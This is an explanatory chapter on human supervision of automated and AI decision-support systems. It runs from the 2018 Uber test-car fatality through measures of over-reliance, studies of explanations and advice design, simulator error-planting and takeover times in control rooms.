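A fatal crash in 2018 shows how supervision can fail when an organisation relies on it as the main safeguard. On the evening of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the operator.

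| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
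| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

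The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she did so 23 times. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same road, she looked away for 26.5 seconds, her longest look away, without incident. The street lighting was good enough, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

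Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a warning, but the crash warning came only a fifth of a second before impact. Like the green "OK" light in the 1993 experiment, the system showed no sign of trouble during the seconds when she needed to act.

She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Even if every run had been uneventful, the rate of serious failures could still have been as high as one in 24 runs under the 3/*n* rule. Rational sampling is still a poor defence of what she did, because watching the road was her job and Uber banned phone use at the wheel. The laboratory finding that people monitor well when they have no other task came from 30-minute sessions, and it may not hold over a long shift of uneventful loops, when a person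 may find other things to do.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely used it to check behaviour, and could not document how often managers had reviewed the video. The operator had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while GM's Cruise used two. The NTSB found that the cut increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

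Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product, but even a much less reliable system might have saved her without any action by the operator. The equivalent in a chemical plant would be disabling an interlock whenever the AI controller was running.

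After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo safety systems on during automated driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's track when the object's classification changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

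## Measuring trust and over-reliance

A control room can collect plenty of data without learning whether its operators would catch a wrong decision. Uber had a similar problem in Tempe, where it recorded video of the operator but rarely checked it. Managers usually ask operators how much they trust the AI system or count how often they accept its recommendations, and both figures are easy to misread.

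### What questionnaires and acceptance rates leave out

Questionnaires measure trust rather than reliance. The best known, the Trust in Automation Scale, asks people to rate 12 statements about a system. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, researchers have validated the scale for current AI applications and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review still concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself show that someone has good judgement.

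People can rely heavily on a system even when they have little trust in it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI answers because of invented facts and weak mathematics, yet they relied on them heavily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI advice.

Acceptance rates measure operators' behaviour, but not whether the advice was right. Suppose the operators in each of three control rooms receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 980.

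| Control room | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

All three rooms have an acceptance rate of 98%. Room A has a good system and an excellent supervisor. Room B has the same system, but its supervisor's 20 rejections stop none of the errors. The supervisor in room C never rejects good advice, but accepts four out of five errors. The override rate is 2% in every room, so it does not distinguish them either.

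Researchers commonly measure reliance by how often people agree with an AI or change their minds after seeing its advice, but neither figure shows whether the agreement or the change was justified. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported the first figure, and eight reported the second. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers have linked the same count of agreements to both well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are supposed to be distinct.

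Accident counts can also show only that over-reliance exists, not how often it happens, because nobody reports the occasions when an operator accepted a wrong setting but a change in the weather prevented an accident. This limitation applies to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which used three language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking.

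### Two rates that take account of who was right

A better measure needs three facts about each case: what the person would have decided alone, what the system advised, and what the right answer was. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses these facts to define two rates.

relative AI reliance = (cases in which a person who was wrong switched to correct advice) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was correct)

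relative self-reliance = (cases in which a person who was right resisted wrong advice) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Suppose two operators of the butadiene tower each work through the same 200 simulated decisions. For each one, they enter their own valve setting, then see the system's recommendation and give a final answer. Assume for simplicity that they would make the same mistakes without the system.

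| Operator alone | System | Cases | First operator's correct final answers | Second operator's correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **170 (85%)** | **180 (90%)** |

Each operator alone would get 150 cases right (75%), and the system alone would get 170 right (85%). Both operators have a relative AI reliance of 80% (32 of 40), so they are equally good at accepting help, but their relative self-reliance is 40% for the first and 90% for the second. With the system, the first operator gets 85% of cases right, which is much better than working alone but no better than the system alone. The second gets 90% right, which is better than either the operator or the system alone.

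Acceptance rate would rank the two operators in the wrong order. If each operator accepts the system's recommendation when both the operator and the system are wrong, the first accepts 184 of the 200 recommendations and the second accepts 174. A manager who took acceptance as a sign of good teamwork would prefer the first operator, who lets through more errors.

Twenty cases is a small sample for such a comparison. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61% for 8 correct refusals out of 20, and about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The intervals don't overlap, so this difference is probably real, but the same test could not distinguish an operator who refuses correctly 60% of the time from one who does so 75% of the time.

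The two rates also leave out the ten cases in which both were wrong, on the reasoning that advice did not mislead someone who would have made the same mistake anyway. That makes sense for measuring how people respond to advice, but the tower still gets ten wrong settings. The omission is most serious for a system that imitates its operators, because it is likely to share many of their errors. Operators could resist nearly all the wrong advice they disagree with and still miss most of the clone's errors, because they would make the same ones. A plant should therefore report the shared errors next to the two rates.

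### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Telling the first operator to be more sceptical is natural advice, but it could reduce accuracy. If the operator then followed the system a quarter less often whenever the two disagreed, correct switches would fall from 32 to 24 and correct refusals would rise from 8 to 11. The total correct would drop from 170 to 165, or 82.5%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They separate how often a person follows the system when the two disagree from how well the person chooses when to follow it. In the example there are 60 disagreements, and someone who could always tell when the system was right would follow it in 40 of them and score 95%. The first operator follows it in 44, which means accepting at least four wrong recommendations, so the best possible score at that rate is 93%.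 The operator scores 85%. Of the ten points lost, two come from following the system too often and eight from following it on the wrong occasions.

The second operator follows the system in 34 disagreements and so relies on it slightly too little. The best possible score at that rate is 92%, so three of the five lost points come from under-reliance. This operator would benefit from accepting a few more recommendations. The first operator needs practice or better instruments to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

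Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition judges reliance with hindsight. Suppose nothing on the operator's screens distinguishes the 20 cases with wrong advice from the 40 with correct advice. The best policy would then be to follow the system every time, which scores 85%. An operator who did this would have a relative self-reliance of zero without having made an error of judgement. Before blaming the operator for a low score, a plant should check whether the operator could see evidence that the advice was wrong.

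The framework also scores decisions by their consequences instead of counting every error equally. This suits valve settings better than a right-or-wrong score, because accepting a setting that is half a point off has almost no effect on the tower, whereas accepting one that is 20 points off could put the product out of specification.

Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change how much they rely on the AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step method. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that, in a study published in August 2026, people relied on AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. If a plant's screens show the recommendation immediately, its operators may be worse at resisting wrong advice on shift than they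 were in a two-step test. One remedy is to give the same cases to two groups, one with the system and one without, and compare their errors.

Closed-loop control needs different measures because the system acts without waiting for the operator to respond. A plant can record the share of the system's errors that operators stop before the process passes a set limit, how long they take to stop them, and how often they stop the system when it was right. The last figure is needed because an operator could catch most errors just by switching the system off often.

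### Testing with good, mediocre and poor output

At Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran the nursing experiment described earlier, which they published in June 2025. Even when the AI's predictions misled participants, the screen showed vital signs and laboratory results that were evidence against those predictions. But the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

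This is why the researchers want joint tests to include good, mediocre and poor output, which Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists as a minimum requirement for deployment. A test with only good output measures the benefit but not the harm. Adding only disastrous output can also mislead, because people may spot such errors easily. Mediocre output shows where operators' corrections begin to fail. On the tower, operators might reject a recommendation that is 20 points off, and an output limit might block it anyway, while one that is four points off gets through.

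The researchers also warn against simply repairing each fault that a test uncovers. Other faults will remain, and a repair can introduce new ones, so AI Frontiers recommends using the results to help people recognise and recover from failures. Testing people with an algorithm is slower and more expensive than scoring the algorithm alone, but most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants, which a large plant could provide.

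The experiment's method transfers to control rooms better than its percentages do. The nurses rated finished cases, whereas a tower operator's decision changes the next set of readings, which may expose a wrong recommendation within minutes or hide it until it is hard to correct. Operators also know their plant, and after months with one controller they may know when it tends to fail, while the students had only ten cases in which to learn this about the algorithm. But operators have other units and alarms to deal with, which could make them worse at checking recommendations.

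Expertise may also help. HospiMedica reports that clinicians in the 2026 study resisted wrong AI guidance better than other participants did, so an operator with 20 years' experience may not do as badly as a student. This is also a reason to test the operators who will use the system, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. The Ohio State team says it has found significant vulnerabilities in every safety-critical field where it has used the method, but its nuclear control-room example, in which an AI alarm filter hides a gradual fall in coolant pressure, is hypothetical.

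### When the combination beats its parts

The second operator's 90% is unusual by the standards of published experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly

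g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = +0.64). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with the AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that reports only the first comparison can truthfully announce an improvement even if its operators and AI together make worse decisions than the AI would make alone.

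Human-AI combinations outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were the stronger of the two (+0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
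| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the tower operators in the example are less likely to judge this well, because they are right in 75% of cases and the system is right in 85%. Improving the system without improving the operators' judgement would widen that gap.

In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those experiments showed a small average gain (+0.22), but they gave only four results, too few to distinguish the gain from no effect. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, which are closer to an operator's work than writing or drawing, showed a loss (−0.27).

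The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published in *AutoAnalysis* and dated 26 October, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone. This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better performance on both comparisons, though the analysis cannot show that the division caused it.

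For the update, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so errors in the data may remain. The update also excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the older 2024 analysis is the closer match for many industrial systems.

Neither analysis shows that a plant should remove its operators. Results varied greatly between experiments, and an average score is a poor measure of performance in the rare failures for which many plants keep an operator. A supervisor who slightly lowers routine performance but prevents one explosion is worth having. But Vaccaro and colleagues show that nobody should assume this benefit, because having a person review the system's output does not by itself ensure the better of the two judgements.

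### What operators say about trust

Surveys and interviews can show where operators expect over-reliance, but they cannot measure it. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers about a collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents judged a simple encounter between ships and then a crowded, ambiguous one, first without and then with the assistant's output.

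The participants trusted the assistant only cautiously. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on positive statements about it. The scores hardly changed between the easy and difficult scenarios. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. In their comments, some worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves, that juniors would not learn to judge traffic, and that a faulty sensor would lead to wrong advice.

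The assistant's advice was always correct, and most respondents had already assessed the situations correctly on their own. Nearly all the cases therefore belong in the first row of the tower table, where operator and system are both right, so they provide no evidence about whether someone would reject wrong advice. The respondents' caution is evidence about their attitudes, but 100 people who opened the survey did not finish it, and their views may have differed.

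British air traffic controllers described a more specific kind of trust to a University of Warwick researcher working with Project Bluebird. In an article republished by Stuff, one controller recalled that colleagues were nervous about an automatic conflict alert at first but soon gained confidence in it. The controller guessed that its predictions were right "98% of the time", and said that "you learn the small minority of situations where it isn't". The controller was in effect claiming high relative self-reliance, which could well be true with a tool that controllers have used for decades. A simulator test could check this by including situations where controllers know the alert is wrong and others they have never met. The article does not give the number of people interviewed.

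Controllers in another survey were less confident about their own habits. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg before her doctorate in aviation law, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the US, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. She reports on allAfrica that the main findings include complacency, over-reliance on automation and fading manual skills. The same controllers said they did not trust AI to do their work, and none knew how their operations already used it.

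These answers are compatible, because a controller can depend on existing automation, having no other way to handle the traffic now, and still distrust "AI" as an idea about the future. A question about trust in AI may therefore not measure controllers' attitudes to the tools they use every day. A survey should name the tool and the decision, for example by asking how often the conflict alert misses a conflict between two climbing aircraft. Researchers should then compare the answers with the tool's record. Hendrikse's article gives no sample size, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

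### Planting errors in a simulator

A good system makes few errors in normal operation, and the right answer often remains unknown, so a plant has to create wrong advice deliberately to measure relative self-reliance. It should not do this on the live process, because an operator might carry out the planted recommendation, and operators who knew about the practice might dismiss a real fault as another test. Airport security software does insert false images of weapons into live X-ray screening, but a bag can wait while the software tells the screener that the image was false, whereas a distillation tower keeps running.

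The simulator used for the test should have no connection through which a setting could reach the plant. Engineers can then build the cases as follows:

1. Start from real situations in the plant's records, including storms, start-ups and faulty sensors. Run several valve settings forward in the simulator and have experienced operators who will not take the test review which ones are acceptable.
2. Take the wrong recommendations from errors that the system made in earlier testing, or feed it a drifting sensor and use what it produces. Random errors are often too easy to spot.
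3. Include small, medium and large errors, and plenty of cases in which the system is right and operators tend to be wrong. Otherwise, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
4. Give operators their usual workload, with the other units, alarms and phone calls.

Trainers should tell operators that simulated sessions may contain wrong advice, but not when it will appear. Afterwards, they should go through every planted error with the operators, so that nobody leaves with a false idea of how the plant behaves. Managers should not use individual scores for discipline. If they do, operators will learn to pass by checking everything in the simulator, and the results will no longer show how they work on a normal shift.

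The hardest choice is how often to plant an error. If the system is wrong in one decision out of 50, collecting 20 wrong recommendations takes 1,000 decisions, or 250 hours at the tower's normal pace. Planting an error in every tenth decision cuts this to 50 hours, but it may put operators on their guard. If it does, the result should be read as how well they catch errors when they expect them. Alternatively, each operator could receive a long run of correct advice followed by a single error. Each session yields only one observation, but testing 25 operators would show how many catch the first error after a long run of correct advice, the situation they are most likely to face at work.

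A plant can also collect some evidence from live operation without planting anything. In advisory mode, when there is time, the screen can hide a random sample of recommendations until the operator enters a proposed setting. Engineers later review the cases where the two differed. On the tower, sampling one decision in 20 would give almost five comparisons a day, or about 1,750 a year.

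## Presenting advice and handing back control

A screen that hides the recommendation until the operator has entered a setting can be used to measure reliance. A plant could also make it normal practice, in the hope that operators who have already committed to an answer are less drawn towards the system's. Designers also have to decide how closely advice should follow the operator's own style, what explanation to attach, how many options to offer, and how to return control when the system cannot continue.

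### Who decides first

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice seems to reduce anchoring, but it reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to find abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

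In a German experiment on recognising objects in road traffic, Söffker and Shyshova (2025, *Reliability or ethics*) found fewer errors when the AI judged before the person. They tested both orders under time limits of 6, 8 and 10 seconds. In the AI-first version, the AI marked objects and a person checked the marks. In the human-first version, the person judged first, and the AI then prompted them to reconsider where the two disagreed. Each version produced 3,390 results, of which about 32% were wrong in the human-first version and 20% in the AI-first version. One summary table in the paper gives roughly the reverse, but its labels appear to be swapped, since the detailed counts and the discussion both favour AI-first.

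In the human-first version, 743 results are listed as corrected by the AI, and 574 of these were incorrect. If these are cases in which people gave way to the AI, answering first did not stop them from abandoning their own answer. The time limit may also have hurt this group, because they had to search the whole picture unaided. Söffker and Shyshova did not measure anchoring or how long people took. They report that the AI alone did best, with an error of 11.3%, but that figure is one minus its mean average precision, a score for object detectors, and not the share of decisions it got wrong.

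Deciding first therefore makes most sense where operators have time and their own judgement is good. On the butadiene tower, entering a setting before seeing the recommendation might take one minute out of every fifteen. If that is too much, the plant could require it only for large moves or when the monitor reports unfamiliar conditions. The system could also wait to give advice until operators need it. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a simplified air traffic system that gives advice only after the controller has made too many "self-complicating" decisions. This keeps the controller working, but it depends on a good measure of decision quality. If the measure is poor, the system would interrupt a controller whose plan was sound but unusual.

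### Advice in the operator's own style

Two European projects tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, a resemblance researchers call *strategic conformance*. In the first, MUFASA, 16 professional controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. They were later given disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that they believed came from automation. Some of this advice replayed their own earlier solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, report that controllers accepted matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

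Even when the advice was a replay of their own solutions, controllers rejected it in 61 of 256 cases (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page. They might have been inconsistent from one day to the next, or have disliked advice from any source.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees, who each solved the same conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one definition of "the same way". Only three did so by a strict definition, which required always turning the same aircraft to the right. The researchers also told a few experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers viewed the human source more favourably in questionnaires, but the label had little effect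 on what they did in the simulator. The test had usable data from only four or five people, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

The second project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from models. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that proposed a change of heading for one aircraft. The advice came from one of three sources:

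- a *personal* model of how that controller had solved the conflict before;
- a *group* model, a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions;
- an *optimised* model, which used reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, and ignored the controllers' preferences.

The researchers also varied how much explanation the screen gave. The lowest level showed only the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also included a sentence stating the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

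Controllers did not consistently favour personal advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with optimised advice than with personal advice. They changed the resulting separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred both personal and group advice to optimised advice.

Much of this probably reflects how the researchers built the models. They had too little data to train a neural network for each person, so they derived the personal models from patterns in each controller's six attempts at a conflict, and most controllers had varied their approach. The optimised model also differed between countries. In Italy it gave advice early, with a target separation of about 7 miles, while in Sweden it gave advice late, with a target of about 10.5. Controllers whose own preferred margin was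 closer to the model's target generally responded better to the advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the evidence is stronger for matching a controller's preferred margin than for personal models in general.

More explanation had no significant overall effect, and if anything made responses less favourable. When the screen stated the intended separation, a controller who preferred a different margin could see the mismatch and correct it. The researchers argue that an explanation should help people judge whether a solution is suitable, which will sometimes mean rejecting it.

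These findings do not show that advice that matches the controller improves the controller's judgement. Participants in the MUFASA follow-up were told that the advice would always solve the conflict, and MAHALO's conditions did not include unsafe advice. The MAHALO project's diagram in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes advice that matches the controller as "doing the right thing", which assumes that the controller was right.

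Suppose a controller working alone would choose badly in 10 of 100 conflicts. An advisory system that copies the controller perfectly gives the same 10 bad answers, so the controller accepts all its advice and still makes 10 errors. An independent system gives bad advice in 5 conflicts, all of which the controller would have handled correctly alone. The controller rejects 4 of these bad suggestions. In the 10 conflicts they would have got wrong, the controller accepts the system's correct advice in 5 and rejects it in the other 5. The controller therefore accepts 91% of the independent system's advice, compared with 100% of the copy's, but makes 6 errors instead of 10.

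Matching is still useful where several solutions are equally safe, because a controller who has to work through an unfamiliar plan during a busy period loses time for no benefit. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust some parameters of an optimising system, and they consider separation margin the most promising. A tower operator could likewise choose between small, frequent valve moves and larger, rarer ones, as long as the choice does not change the limits or the checks on the advice.

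### What AI guidance did in a simulated chemical plant

The experiment closest to a process operator's job used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups.

| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | Procedures on paper |
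| 2 | Ranked by priority | Procedures on paper |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | Procedures on screen and AI recommendations |

Everyone dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty, from a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank to a temperature-control failure that could overheat the reactor. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning. The probabilistic model identified the likely fault and a safe range for the next setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and reinforcement learning supplied a specific value, such as 5.6. The system ignored any value outside the range.

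*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the third and fourth groups, each with about two dozen people. People with the AI acted sooner, cleared the critical alarm sooner, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lower task load. But the final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The gains in speed were clear for the two easier faults but not for the hardest, where an operator would most want help.

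The comparison between the groups shows that situation awareness was lower with the AI, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. The difference appeared when researchers asked participants during the faults what they saw, planned and expected. There was no significant difference when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, so they may not have noticed what they were missing. Eye tracking showed that during the critical alarm, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. This may explain their lower awareness, because working through a procedure, though slower, leads the operator through the readings that show what is wrong.

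Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and that some used the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both. The two could seem to conflict because the AI gave only the steps that the current state called for, while the procedure gave all of them. Participants who thought the two conflicted tended to stop using the AI. A plant could avoid this by marking the AI's recommended step inside the written procedure and showing why the AI had skipped the others.

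Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and counted distance from them as error, so the experiment did not test whether participants could reject bad advice. An operator who quickly follows any advice, good or bad, would score well.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

One experiment did include wrong advice. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning to review alerts from an AI that detects cyberattacks on drones. A third saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also had a dashboard that showed how much each measurement had contributed to the verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could get the same evidence by asking a chatbot.

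All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the AI was wrong about six of them. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Participants gave a first answer, used the interface and then gave a final answer.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
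| Wrong first answers changed to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate overall but much worse at resisting wrong advice. Both effects arose because explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI judged 14 of the 20 alerts correctly, so someone who always copied it would have scored 70%, almost exactly what the chatbot group scored. With a less accurate AI, the same tendency could have lowered their scores.

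All three groups had committed to an answer first, yet when the AI was wrong, people with the chatbot abandoned most of their correct answers. Deciding first therefore gives little protection against wrong advice if a fluent argument for it follows. The figures for individuals are noisy because each person saw at most six wrong verdicts. The participants were auditing past alerts, with no drone in the air. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the difference between having explanations and not having them.

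The chatbot's explanations described why the AI reached its verdict, which is possible even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the tower's level sensor reads higher than the true level. The system recommends a lower setting and adds that the level is rising and rain is forecast. The explanation accurately describes how the system reached its recommendation, and it makes the error more convincing.

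An explanation helps people reject bad advice when it gives them something they can check against other evidence more easily than they could work out the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. Mazes suit this kind of checking unusually well, because a line drawn through a wall is plainly wrong. In the tower example, the screen could show that the recommendation assumes a level of 56%, next to the second gauge's reading of 49%. MAHALO's sentence about the intended separation worked similarly, since controllers could compare it with a margin they already had in mind.

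A designer can test whether an on-screen explanation mainly informs operators or persuades them by running the simulator's planted errors with the explanation on and off. If operators resist fewer of the errors with it on, the explanation is persuading more than informing, even if they say it is useful. The chatbot group rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated its own (4.10 against 3.90).

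### Several options instead of one

When a tool offers several options, the operator chooses between them instead of approving a single answer. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has such a tool, GridOptions, in its control room. Wind and solar power make congestion more frequent. A line is congested when more electricity would flow through it than it can safely carry. Operators can often relieve a line by switching connections so that power takes another route, or by paying power stations to change their output.

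Often no single measure is best. One might cost nothing but need six switching operations, while another needs only one but leaves the line close to its limit. A tool that recommends only one measure applies its own weighting of cost against risk. An operator who sees the alternatives side by side can apply knowledge the tool lacks, for instance that a crew is working at one of the substations.

The options presented to an operator may all share one error. If three valve settings for the tower all rest on the same faulty level reading, choosing the middle one feels like judgement but doesn't correct the error. The options should therefore differ in approach as well as amount, and each should be shown with its assumptions. The list should include "wait and check the sensor", because listing only actions implies that the operator has to act.

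Comparing options also takes time. An operator planning tomorrow's grid can study five, but one with two minutes before a line trips may do better with a single prepared measure. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster therefore design different patterns of collaboration for different timeframes. They describe current tools, including GridOptions, as one-way assistance that provides context and recommendations without true collaboration. In a two-way version, the operator could rule out the substation where the crew is working and get a new set of options. Daily use of GridOptions does not show that operators choose better with it. A test would need to compare their choices from a list with their responses to a single recommendation, including cases where every option is bad.

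### How long a takeover takes

An operator who receives advice is involved in each decision, but one who is handed back control may have been busy with another unit. Driving simulators have produced the most measurements of how people take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied 26 drivers in non-emergency situations. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after the car prompted them, and they took longer when they had been reading.

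Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation switched off. A designer who measured only how long drivers took to touch the wheel would badly underestimate the time they need to regain control.

These times do not transfer directly to a control room. A driver can see the road at a glance, whereas a plant operator has to piece together the state of the process from dozens of readings, and the process may respond many minutes after a valve moves. The two studies still support designing for slow takeovers as well as average ones, and measuring recovery separately from the first action. The formaldehyde researchers made this separation by recording the time to the first control action, to the last necessary one and to the clearing of the critical alarm.

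### Handing over too late

How much time an operator has to take over depends largely on when the system requests it. If an automatic controller silently compensates for a growing fault until it can compensate no further, the operator takes over a process with no margin left and no visible history of trouble.

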